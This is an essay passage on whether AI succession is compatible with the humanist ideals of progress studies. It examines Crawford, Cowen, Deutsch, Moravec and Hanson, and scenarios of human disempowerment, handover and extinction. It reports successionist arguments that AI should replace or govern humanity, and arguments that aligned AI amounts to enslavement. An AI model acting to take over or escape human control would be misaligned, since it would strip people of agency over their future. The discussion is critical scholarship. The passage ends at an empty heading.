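# Humanist ideals of progress and the acceptance of AI as humanity's successor

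## The disagreement and its terms

Many people who favour new technology expect artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass humans at most or all mental work, but they disagree about what should happen then. Some hold that people must stay in charge of the world, and that losing control to machines would be a catastrophe even if nobody died. Others regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, or see little to regret if it takes over. The disagreement matters to progress studies, a small intellectual movement that is friendly to technology but usually judges it by what it does for people.

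Technologists with similar expectations of AI can respond to them very differently. In a 2023 essay on techno-optimism, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that AI stands "a serious chance" of "becoming the new apex species on the planet" (quoted in FXStreet, 2023). Buterin took this as a reason to act. A writer for Fortune (2023) found in the essay new ideas on how people might avoid ending up as the pets of machine overlords.

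Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, also expects machines to overtake us. In October 2026 he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system, a role Musk gives to humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace our species, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to people afterwards. Still, he measures humanity's success by the superintelligence it starts, while Buterin asks what happens to the humans.

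### Progress studies and technology optimism

Progress studies got its name in July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an article in The Atlantic. Cowen reprinted part of it in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They defined progress as the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that has "raised standards of living over the past couple of centuries". They complained that scholars study its causes in pieces. Someone who wants to know how to select and train talented students, for example, would have to read psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, economists and sports statisticians, who don't necessarily attend the same conferences. Cowen and Collison wanted a field that would bring together research on progress and serve "the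 deeper goal of speeding it up". They also wanted it to recommend policies that would produce more "useful progress", a phrase from the article quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019).

The response was more a social movement than an academic discipline. Collison's list of what followed includes a new online magazine, Works in Progress. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a conversation with Jason Crawford, Clara Collier places the movement's roots among "California techies crossed with wonky economists". Crawford has written much of the movement's philosophy. He worked in software and start-ups for 18 years before founding the nonprofit Roots of Progress Institute, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Jason Crawford*.

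Crawford's essays also show most clearly how progress studies differs from general enthusiasm for technology. In The Roots of Progress' *What is progress?*, Crawford separates progress in capabilities, which is growth in our ability to do whatever we choose, from progress in outcomes, which is movement toward what is actually good. A more powerful AI model is by definition progress in capabilities, but whether it is progress in outcomes depends on what one thinks is good, which for Crawford is human well-being. A writer for Reason, observing the movement from outside, likewise noted that it judges progress by "outcomes for individual human beings".

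The other difference concerns prediction. In The Roots of Progress' *An intellectual core for the progress movement*, Crawford names progress, humanism and agency as the movement's three premises and deliberately leaves out "optimism". The word can mean either a resolve to act with confidence or a forecast that things will turn out well, and Crawford worries that people who confuse the two become complacent.

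Optimism about technology does not require a human standard. The clearest case is effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022 that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Its principles, which *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reproduces, include the charge that a strict focus on improving human beings is "an awfully anthropocentric view of intelligence", and the prediction that people will one day look back on that focus much as we look back on the belief that the sun circles the earth. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, Crawford loved the boldness of e/acc but called it a meme and not a philosophy, and feared that builders would need more than a mood to guide them. An accelerationist and a progress writer could support the same power plants and chip factories for years before discovering that they wanted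 different things from them.

### Four outcomes

Talk of AI "taking over" or "replacing" people runs together at least four different futures.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Who directs the future? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | AI, or nobody | Machines take the land and energy that people need for growing food, and the last people die. |
| Disempowerment | Yes | AI | Everyone draws a good income from AI-run firms, but no vote, strike or boycott changes what firms or governments do. |
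| Handover | Yes | AI, by human decision | A world assembly gives an AI the permanent right to make the laws. |
| Self-transformation | It depends what counts as a person | The changed people | Over decades a woman replaces failing parts of her brain with electronics, until nothing of the original is left. |

A few people openly welcome human extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", in which Davis suggests that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that creating our successors might fulfil our purpose. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, has heard others there say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced us, though she doubts that the view is common.

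Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's power to direct its own future, whether or not people survive or live comfortably. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without an AI rebellion if firms and governments keep choosing AI over people because it does the work better, until human wishes no longer affect what happens. The paper distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while their share of economic influence shrinks toward zero. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This can end in extinction. Relative disempowerment is the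 harder case for a theory of value, because the usual measures of welfare may show nothing wrong. The paper nonetheless calls it an enormous loss of human potential.

A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing power from people to AI, with people expected to live on. An irreversible handover is one way people could become disempowered, and it differs from the others in that people consent to it. But a company or a government could hand over power on behalf of billions who were never asked, and Teslo wonders what part the consent of most of humanity would play. The idea became the subject of a public quarrel in late 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disavowed it and critics such as Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, refused to accept the disavowal.

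Transhumanists advocate self-transformation, which means using technology to change and extend ourselves, perhaps beyond recognition. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, insists on distinguishing this from replacement by AI. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) contrasts future beings who are "extensions of us" with newly built machines that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres places Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the side of self-transformation because Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive. But Torres thinks the distinction makes little difference in the end, because enhanced beings would find ordinary humans useless and in the way, and our species would die out regardless. This is a guess about motives, and it assumes that beings who began as people, and who may have ordinary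 parents, would value ordinary people only for their usefulness.

### Humanism, agency and succession

"Humanism" here means the view that change should be judged by its effect on human well-being. A humanist assessing a new dam considers the homes it will power and the families it will displace, and counts the flooded valley as a loss only to the extent that people needed or loved it. Crawford's example of the opposite view is the biologist David Graber, who valued wild nature for its own sake and held that human happiness matters less than "a wild and healthy planet".

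The word also has a stronger sense. In The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, humanists are people who assume that only humans can create meaning and value in the universe. One can measure progress by human well-being without believing this. Transhumanists, according to the essay, think a universe without minds would be meaningless, but do not require that the minds be human. Someone who holds that view can see machines replace humanity and feel that nothing essential has been lost.

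Human agency is people's power to shape their own lives and their common future. A town has it when its residents can vote to build a bridge, build it, and later vote to close it. Crawford also uses "agency" for the belief that people have this power. Either can exist without the other. Residents may be sure that nothing they do matters when their votes still count, or believe they have this power when machines have already settled the questions they are voting on.

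AI succession means that artificial minds take over humanity's leading role or its place in the world. The term covers both a future in which AI systems run science, industry and space exploration while people live quietly on the margins, and a future with no people. A successionist thinks that such a change would be good or that nobody should resist it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who sees AI as humanity's offspring, is a prominent example. People who want AI to govern need not be successionists, since they may expect it to look after people better than people do.

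### The hypothesis

These terms allow a testable explanation of the disagreement, which is that Buterin and Musk measure progress differently. If the standard is human well-being, a future in which humanity has permanently lost control counts as a failure, however advanced its machines. That same future may count as a triumph, and a person can accept it without alarm, if the standard is something else, such as the total amount of intelligence in the universe.

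The explanation contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that anyone who holds the humanist standard and thinks the matter through will regard disempowerment as a catastrophe. A humanist who is content to see AI in charge would be evidence against this. The second is that people who reject the standard will not be alarmed. An alarmed person with some other standard would be evidence against that claim.

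There are reasons to doubt both. Relative disempowerment challenges the claim that humanism is enough, because a humanist's response to it depends on what they include in well-being. A humanist who counts only health, comfort and happiness might accept, or even prefer, a prosperous life under AI rule. It would be harder to accept for someone who thinks that making real choices is part of living well. The humanist standard may therefore give reason for alarm only if it already includes agency.

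A more obvious difficulty for the claim that alarm requires humanism is that many different kinds of people are alarmed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call for keeping humans in charge of AI, has been endorsed by the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A trade unionist may be defending jobs, while a Christian may object that machines are usurping a place God gave to human beings, a reason that does not make human well-being the final standard. Endorsements cannot settle the point, since an organisation can sign without revealing its theory of value, and plenty of Christians and trade unionists are humanists in the sense used here. But they suggest that the claim is more likely to hold if it covers only people who already welcome technological progress, because their alarm is less likely to come from a religious or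 protective objection to AI.

A person's level of worry is also hard to interpret because it combines how likely they think disempowerment is with how bad they think it would be, and only the second bears on the hypothesis. Suppose, crudely, that worry equals probability times badness. Someone who gives disempowerment a 1 percent chance and a badness of 100 has a worry of 1, and someone who gives it a 90 percent chance and a badness of 1 has a worry of 0.9. The two would sound about equally calm, though the first considers the outcome a hundred times worse.

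Much of the published argument is about how likely human disempowerment is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, criticizes the mechanism by which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose power gradually. A reader could accept every objection in it and still agree that the result would be terrible if it came. A progress writer who ignores disempowerment may likewise accept the humanist standard but think the forecast is wrong.

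Calm can also come from resignation. Teslo describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected superintelligent AI to rule over humanity permanently. He told her that he did not prefer this outcome, but he thought superintelligence was unstoppable and saw no alternative. This way of thinking is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* recounts that Hegel and Marx believed history moves toward its goal by its own laws, a view that leaves little room for human agency. Hegel, however, thought the goal was freedom and so had a reason to welcome it. The employee thought the outcome was inevitable but had no such reason to welcome it, and even certainty that people will lose control is no reason to think that they should.

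## What progress studies means by progress: human well-being and human agency

In the essay *Progress, Humanism, Agency*, Jason Crawford defines the progress movement by three premises and contrasts each with an opposing outlook. One of those outlooks is fatalism. Crawford had in mind chiefly people who expect economic growth to run out, but the laboratory employee who saw no alternative to rule by superintelligent AI was close to fatalism too.

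### Three premises and their opposites

The historical premise is the least controversial. Material living standards have risen so much in about 200 years that the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calls the rise "the Great Fact". Declinists still think the world is getting worse. They may hold that cars aren't worth the accidents and congestion, or that energy isn't worth the pollution, and a few regard even agriculture as a mistake.

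Calling the rise in living standards good requires a standard of value. Crawford's is humanism, which holds that the good is whatever helps people lead better lives. For him, better lives are longer, healthier and happier, and offer more choice and opportunity, so his idea of well-being already includes some agency. They also include adventure, romance, beauty and knowledge. Crawford sees the opposite of humanism as romanticism about either nature or the past, and he thinks this explains why progress has critics on both sides of politics. The left objects to environmental damage, and the right to materialism and decadence. He answers both that people come first, even if better lives require altering a landscape or giving up a tradition.

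In this essay, agency is a belief rather than a goal. People who hold it think we have a large degree of control over our destiny, so progress can continue but might not. Fatalists think we have little control. Some say complex systems are beyond our understanding and too dangerous to tinker with, and others say growth must stop when natural resources run out. Crawford thinks many fatalists mistakenly assume that no breakthroughs will come because they can't see any coming.

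Crawford wrote the essay against critics of industry. The only rivals to human well-being that he considers are nature and tradition, and he doesn't discuss accelerationists who want more technology than he does and care less about what it does for humans. The essay's standard excludes welcoming machines as humanity's replacement, but Crawford doesn't argue there against anyone who prefers a different standard. He also calls his three ideas "necessary and sufficient" to motivate a progress movement. They may well be sufficient, but humanism is necessary only if "progress" already means human progress. Otherwise, a person who values intelligence for its own sake also has a motive to study progress and speed it up.

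Toward the end of the essay, Crawford lists questions for the movement to debate, including what well-being consists of, which desires are legitimate, whether to add up different people's well-being as utilitarians do, and whether animals count. When a reader complained that the standard was vague, he replied that this was deliberate, because people in the movement disagree about how to interpret and measure well-being.

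The same reader, Alex, asked how anyone would measure agency. A mountaineer and a conscript who run the same risk of death would score the same on a simple count of expected years of healthy life, although the mountaineer chose the danger and the state imposed it on the conscript. Alex knew of no figures comparing the value of agency with that of a longer life. Another reader wanted to drop humanism and define progress as the growth of human agency. Under that definition, clean water and women's rights count as progress because people can do so little without them. Someone else warned that believers in state planning and believers in free markets will both claim to believe in human agency but mean the agency of different people.

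That warning matters a good deal for AI. A person could freely choose a job, a spouse and a city while living under a government that no human could influence. Individual agency would then be high and collective agency close to zero.

### The Techno-Humanist Manifesto

Crawford took up several of the open questions in a book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He finished serialising the first draft in October 2025, according to the *Manifesto* page of his newsletter, and MIT Press is to publish a revised version. The Roots of Progress Institute's page for the book defines techno-humanism as the view that advances in science and industry are good "not in themselves" but for the better lives that people get from them.

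Crawford takes his definition of humanism from the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. He quotes it in *Ode to Man*, the third chapter of his own book, as the goal of "maximizing human flourishing", which includes life, health, happiness, freedom, knowledge, love and "richness of experience". Pinker lists freedom beside happiness without ranking them. A doctor can judge penicillin good without a ranking, because recovered patients are both happier and freer, but someone deciding whether to live comfortably under an AI government would need one.

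*Ode to Man* mostly defends the idea that humans deserve to flourish, and it again argues against environmental views. Crawford cites a philosopher who wrote in the New York Times in 2018 that human extinction "might just be a good thing" because of what we do to other creatures. He responds by praising our ability to understand the universe, to cooperate, to criticise and improve our own institutions, and to love other species for no evolutionary reason. He concludes that humans deserve reverence and that "no entity in the universe deserves" it more.

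Crawford compares humans with other animals, but his reasoning could also apply to machines. If our capacity for science, art and sympathy is the reason we deserve to flourish, then a machine with more of these capacities would seem to deserve it at least as much. Crawford also speaks of love for humanity, which might not depend on our capacities, just as parents don't transfer their love to a more talented child next door. But he presents the love and the admiration together, and the difference between them matters only when something more admirable than us might exist.

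The chapter also argues that a larger population is better for everyone in it. If a genius is one person in a million, each extra billion people brings another thousand geniuses, and a bigger society has more jobs, cuisines and possible spouses to choose from. Much of this argument is about what other minds can do for each of us, so artificial inventors could supply some of the same benefits, as long as people still existed to enjoy them.

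In *Surrender of the Gods*, Crawford affirms anthropocentrism, which means putting humans at the centre of morality, and holds that animal welfare matters only through our sympathy for animals. He regards concern for animals as a luxury that people buy with technology and wealth. Some Native American hunters drove whole herds of bison off cliffs, while shoppers today pay extra for free-range eggs. Crawford thinks this is the only consistent position that deserves to be called humanism, but he calls it extreme and doesn't expect all techno-humanists to share it. Some of his colleagues in the movement give moral weight to all sentient experience, so they could in principle count the experiences of machines.

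Crawford argues that nothing can be good for nature as such, because nature is not one thing with goals. What helps the zebra, for example, harms the lion. This is a fair objection to treating an ecosystem as though it had interests. But it doesn't apply to the interests of a single zebra, which can suffer, and it wouldn't apply to those of a conscious machine with desires of its own.

#### Well-being as fulfilling one's values

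The book's account of well-being bears most directly on AI. It begins with how much money improves people's lives. Output per person in Canada rose about thirtyfold between 1820 and 2022, from $1,441 to $45,530 after inflation, but Canadians may not be enormously better off. Richer people report more happiness than poorer people in the same country, though the link is much weaker over time. In Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia, reported well-being stayed flat for years while the economy grew.

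Crawford argues in *Why happiness is not the best indicator of well-being* that happiness is a flawed measure because it depends on recent events and on expectations. When he was 17 and living in his parents' basement, he felt that his life was going well, but he would not say so in the same circumstances in his mid-40s. Surveys therefore measure something closer to how fast a life is improving than to how good it is. Crawford prefers to ask whether people can achieve their goals and fulfil their values, which include the "projects, activities, relationships, and ideals" that the philosopher Valerie Tiberius lists.

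He illustrates this with his infant daughter. Other people fed her, bathed her and carried her from room to room. If ease were the point of life, she would already have had all she needed, but she crawled off her clean white mat to touch the curtains, pull clothes out of drawers and eat the tag under the sofa.

The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks people would be satisfied if machines merely fed and entertained them, but a weaker one to someone who favours AI rule. The child wanted to explore, and she did so without any control over the house, which her parents ran. A kind AI could leave people free to climb mountains, raise children and study the stars, and could even keep the mountains difficult. Crawford also insists that technology can't choose people's values for them. An AI that picked everyone's aims would fail his test however content people were, but one that ran the government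 and left private aims alone might pass it, at least for people who had no wish to govern.

#### Agency as the story of progress

Well-being leaves this question open, but the chapter on agency comes closer to answering it. In The Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, part 1*, Crawford retells history as the expansion of human agency, by which he now means actual control and not just a belief in it. Nomads ate what they found, and ironmakers ran furnaces by feel because they had no thermometers. As people learned what disease was and what to do about it, pandemics killed a smaller share of the populations they reached: 30 percent or more for the Black Death, about 3 percent for the influenza of 1918 and about 0.3 percent for covid.

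Crawford describes the earlier world as one "ruled by the gods", and he quotes a London clergyman who preached against smallpox inoculation in 1722. The clergyman argued that God sends disease and that people had no business finding fault with his administration or taking over the work. That world awkwardly resembles a future in which a wise AI runs everything and people trust its decisions. Crawford objects to the rule of the gods because it left people sick and hungry, and because it left them with no say. Only the second objection would apply to a kind AI, since it would cure diseases like smallpox.

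Crawford does consider an early fear of machine rule. In 1863 Samuel Butler warned that people were becoming slaves to their machines and proposed destroying them all. Crawford replies that by this reasoning a peasant is a slave to the weather and the soil, and that it is better to depend on systems we design than on luck. This reply works well for steam engines, which have no aims and which people can redesign or switch off. It doesn't cover a system that sets its own aims and that nobody can switch off. Crawford pictures people as managers of AI and doesn't expect to end up with such a system.

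Still, he ends the chapter by saying that material progress has given us agency and that this is the greatest praise he can give it. That goes well beyond the original essay, which treated agency as a belief about how the world works. The chapter makes agency progress's main achievement, and a person who accepted that would have a reason to regret losing agency, even to a kind ruler.

### Growth and knowledge as rival standards

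Two other books have greatly influenced people in and around the movement. One appears to measure progress by economic growth and the other by the growth of knowledge. Either standard would be much easier for machines to meet without us.

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Tyler Cowen argues that society should hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. He summarised the argument in the lead essay of a debate, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. It starts from the problem that most policies help some people and hurt others, and it is hard to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen argues that the weighing is easy when differences in wealth are large. For example, life in Denmark today is better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930. If so, we can endorse whatever reliably makes a society much richer.

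Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's. An extra two percentage points of growth a year makes income about three times as high after 55.5 years as it would otherwise have been. Cowen also denies that well-being matters less because it lies far in the future, so he gives these distant gains great weight.

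Cowen values growth for what it does for people, rather than as an end in itself. The book's opening summary, reprinted by AIER, an American economic research institute, begins with "Growth is good" and then lists relieved misery, greater happiness and opportunity, and longer lives. His concept of wealth, which he calls Wealth Plus, is also broader than gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, because it includes leisure and environmental sustainability. A Cato Institute review, *Stubborn Attachments*, objects that people will never agree on what belongs in Wealth Plus. It cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, under realistic conditions, no procedure can turn everyone's preferences into a consistent social preference without imposing it on them.

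Cowen's ideal also includes agency. In a reply to critics, Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019), he quotes the book's vision of a society in which "individuality, happiness, and autonomy flower to their maximum extent". The progress writer Eli Dourado, defending Cowen in Cato Unbound's *Economic Growth Isn’t Just Ethical. It’s Sublime* (2019), calls growth fundamental to human well-being, partly "through correlation with other plural values". That correlation could break if AI-run firms traded only with one another while people grew poorer. GDP could then soar, but Cowen's reason for caring about it would no longer apply.

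Cowen is a pluralist who thinks that truth, beauty and justice can matter beyond their effect on anyone's happiness or preferences. He describes the benefits of growth as benefits to human beings and admits that the book gives little guidance on weighing humans against nature. His pluralism leaves room for a reader to value a world of machine science and machine art, although his commitment to human rights would restrict how anyone could bring that world about.

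The physicist David Deutsch appears to offer a purer alternative. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that all progress, theoretical and practical, has come from one human activity, "the quest for what I call good explanations" (quoted in *Book Review*, a summary of the book). For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of a goddess, but a different goddess with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the earth's axis also explains the seasons, and almost no detail of that explanation can be changed without ruining it. Deutsch writes that the only progress to have been both rapid and lasting began around the time of the scientific revolution (passage reproduced in *Books*, David Deutsch's website).

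This is a theory of what causes progress, and one can accept it without thinking that knowledge is the only thing worth having. In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, but this presupposes some other account of why war, for example, is an evil. His own definition of progress, which The Roots of Progress quotes, includes moral values, art and "every aspect of human welfare". A reader commenting on the same *Book Review* says that Deutsch rejects utilitarianism, believes in individual rights, and thinks it wrong to cut off the means of creating knowledge at any level, whether from a person or a nation.

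On that reading, Deutsch has more reason than Cowen to dislike a comfortable life under AI. If AI solved all problems before people encountered them, knowledge might grow faster than ever while people stopped creating any. Deutsch writes of a state without problems, and therefore without creative thought, "Its other name is death" (Goodreads, *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*). But his standard doesn't favour our species as such, because he would consider a machine that could create explanations a person.

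### Four futures

The standards are easier to compare on particular cases, so the table applies them to four futures in which AI becomes far more capable than people. It uses output and knowledge in their simplest forms, which are cruder than anything Cowen or Deutsch defends. In the future with a kind AI, the AI rules permanently, stays kind, and leaves people free in their private lives. In the economy that grows without benefiting people, AI-run firms build mines and data centres for one another while food becomes harder to afford. In the last future, people stop having children and die old and content, and the artificial minds that follow them are conscious and happy.

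| Future | Output | Knowledge | Human well-being | Human agency | Well-being of all minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI under human direction | High | High | High | High | High, unless AIs can suffer and people treat them badly |
| Comfortable people under a kind AI | High | High | High if comfort, love and private projects are enough | High in private life, none over the common future | High |
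| An economy that grows without benefiting people | High | High | Low | Low | Low, unless the AIs have good lives |
| A peaceful end of humanity, then flourishing artificial minds | High | High | None once people are gone | None once people are gone | High, perhaps the highest |

Output and knowledge don't distinguish these futures, because capable machines would produce goods and discoveries no matter who was in charge or whether any human benefited. A person who took either as the final standard would have no objection to any of the four.

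By the standard of human well-being, the economy that leaves people poor is not progress. The standard also counts against the peaceful end of humanity, but only with a further premise, because nobody in that future suffers and the last people live well. The premise is that more flourishing human lives are better than fewer, which may be what Pinker means by "maximizing." Crawford, who wants a large and growing population, would certainly agree. A humanist who cares only about people who exist at some point, and not about how many there are, would find the peaceful end harder to condemn.

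Counting the well-being of all minds can reverse that verdict. If the artificial minds are happier than we are, or far more numerous, the future without people could count as better. Crawford's colleagues who value all sentient experience would need another reason to reject this conclusion.

Collective human agency is the strictest of the five. Only AI under human direction satisfies it, and it is the only one that clearly excludes rule by a benevolent AI.

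### Where well-being and agency part

Progress writers have rarely needed to choose between well-being and agency, because most technology has served both. Before the 20th century, keeping house meant hauling water from a well and spending a whole day each week on laundry. Plumbing and washing machines made life easier and helped women take paid work. Women's participation in the American workforce rose from 23 percent in 1910 to 60 percent by the end of the century. As long as tools like these only carry out purposes that people already have, making people better off is nearly the same as making them more able to do what they want.

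Crawford's idea of progress assumes that gains in capability lead, on the whole, to gains in what matters. But he rejects the 19th-century belief that progress is inevitable and that moral improvement always keeps pace with material improvement. He says that progress "must be steered", which leaves open who should steer it.

Agency and well-being have changed in opposite directions at least once, when people began farming. Crawford calls agriculture a major leap forward in human agency because people could choose what to grow and build lasting homes. But he grants that early farmers probably worked harder than hunter-gatherers and were shorter, a sign of worse nutrition. A kind AI would do the reverse, giving people more health and comfort but less control.

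A humanist's judgment of that exchange depends on how much they value self-government. Suppose we score comfort and collective agency from 0 to 10, and define well-being as comfort plus some weight times agency. Human direction gets 8 for each, because people make mistakes. Rule by a kind AI gets 10 for comfort and 0 for agency, so its total is 10 whatever the weight. Human direction scores lower, at 9.6, if the weight is 0.2, but higher, at 10.4, if the weight is 0.3. These numbers are invented, and as Alex complained, nobody has real ones. But two people could agree on every fact about this future and accept Pinker's definition of humanism, yet disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

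A humanist might try to avoid the problem by valuing agency only as a safeguard, since people who can dismiss a bad ruler can protect their own well-being. This is a strong practical reason not to give up control, but it doesn't apply to the case in the table, where the AI never turns bad. Anyone who still objects to that future must think that people lose something by not governing themselves, even when they would govern worse.

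## AI as humanity's descendants: the arguments from inheritance and evolution

One argument for accepting AI succession is that intelligent machines would be our children, so we should feel about them as parents do. People don't think it a disaster that they grow old and their children take over the farm, the firm and the country and run them differently. Defenders of this argument often add that succession is the next stage of evolution, and that nobody can stop it or should want to. The argument from parenthood depends on what machines would inherit from us, but the argument from evolution could apply even if they inherited nothing.

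### The argument from inheritance

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison with children famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity finds itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he welcomed it. His reasoning starts from the fact that people pass on information through culture as well as DNA. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes learning as a faster kind of evolution, because it doesn't need a new body for each experiment. Culture still depends on human beings, but Moravec argues that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next.

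Moravec also estimated when this might become possible. The retina sends the brain about a million results ten times a second, and a computer program needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so matching the retina would take at least a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every 20 years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over 20 years and a personal computer to match it in 40.

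The calculation concerns computing power and leaves open what the resulting minds would care about. Moravec (1999) assumed an answer in *Robot*, where he wrote that intelligent machines would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values", and could therefore count as children of our minds.

With the steps written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We make these minds, and they carry on our culture.
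2. Minds that we make and that carry on our culture are our children.
3. Good parents accept that their children will surpass them and take their place.
4. So we should accept that AI will surpass us and take our place.

#### What the machines would inherit

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. DNA held nearly all of these for billions of years, but Hanson thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. Developers are now giving AI systems our tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and he expects those systems to pass them on when they help build their successors. He therefore thinks that anyone whose instinct is to fight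 AIs for being strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Some readers took Hanson's use of "descendants" as a metaphor, but he replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he meant it as a technical term. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he argues, a thing's descendants are the similar later things that it causes. Someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles has descendants in this sense, though not valuable ones, since the pebbles share few features with the kicker and soon stop rolling. A novelist's descendants include the novel and any similar novels it inspires.

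On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson muddles different lines of inheritance. A meme is a piece of culture that spreads by copying, such as a tune or a recipe. AIs would inherit our memes but none of our DNA, and memes and DNA can compete. The post gives falling birth rates as an example, since time and money spent on learning and spreading ideas can't also go to raising babies. On this view, people who object to AI succession are "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage", which is not an evolutionary mistake. The theory of birth rates is contestable, but a culture can flourish while the families who created it die out.

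One reader of Overcoming Bias complained that Hanson never argues that we should care about having AI descendants. The word "descendant" normally evokes a parent's feelings, but a definition broad enough to include pebbles gives no reason to have them. Natural selection can't give one either. It works against couples who use contraception, and few people conclude that those couples are doing something wrong.

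Hanson suggests that the descendants who most deserve our indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, harm our other descendants least, and are most likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria. But our human grandchildren are descendants too, and an AI that took over their world might harm them greatly. His criteria therefore favour AI only if it treats people well, which his opponents doubt.

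Inheriting a culture also needn't mean inheriting its values. An AI trained on every book ever written would know a great deal about mercy but might still not be merciful. Parents can accept being surpassed by their children partly because they expect them to care about much the same things. A commenter on Overcoming Bias attributed this to biology. He wrote that he could be fairly sure his children wouldn't seem monstrous to him, because any value they held was probably already present somewhere in the human gene pool, whereas only physics limits a machine's values.

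Hanson tends to reply that human values change anyway. *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange in which the AI researcher Katja Grace worried about AIs that want only to make a profit, and Hanson answered that people already want to make a profit. They do, but most of them want the money for something else, such as a house or a daughter's education. A world of beings that wanted only profit would have lost what the profit was for. A critic quoted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* suggests that Hanson may expect AI values to stay close to ours, in which case the dispute is about facts, not philosophy. This seems right. If machines would share our values, the comparison with children has some force, but mostly because of the shared values rather than the descent.

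#### Whether children displace their parents

Human parents make way for their children slowly, mostly because they age, which their children don't cause. In the meantime, the parents keep their homes, savings and votes. A daughter who forced her healthy parents off the family farm could not excuse it by saying she was their child. AI could become more capable than people while billions of people, many still in school, want to keep running their own affairs.

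Hanson answers that future AIs don't exist yet, so they are not rivals living alongside us. He compares fearing AI to keeping everyone on Earth in case the people who leave for space one day outnumber those who stay, and perhaps kill them. He grants that once people live in both places, it might make sense for each group to promote its own side. Before then, he thinks, evolution gives us no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another.

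But the people who may later be on the weaker side are already alive, or will be the children of people who are. They can avoid creating a stronger rival far more easily than they can compete with one. It would also be sensible to ask how settlers were likely to treat the Earth before letting them leave. Hanson's calm depends on his forecast that AIs are nowhere near able or inclined to kill us. He wrote in 2023 that AIs were at least decades from replacing people at most job tasks, a forecast that already looks doubtful.

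Kinship doesn't guarantee good treatment. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the computer scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He thought parents should give a son good values in case he becomes president, but shouldn't plan for him to do so. When Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, Patel said probably not, but that people teach their children honesty without settling what morality is.

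Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* similarly argues that the way to make good AIs is to understand how to make good people, which is "the problem that parents have always had". But parents have a large advantage over AI developers, because evolution has already given infants feelings much like their parents' own. Even so, parents don't hand over the car keys until the child can drive. The family comparison therefore supports bringing AIs up carefully and transferring responsibility to them slowly.

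Hanson and Sutton both object to keeping AIs as permanent servants. Hanson says that people who demand fully aligned AI, whose aims match human ones, are asking for minds that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said at a 2023 conference that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and proposed regarding some of them as citizens. If AIs have interests of their own, this is a serious objection about how to treat the ones that exist, but it is not a reason to create them. Similarly, a couple who can't give a child a decent life wrong nobody by deciding not to have one.

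#### Who agreed to it

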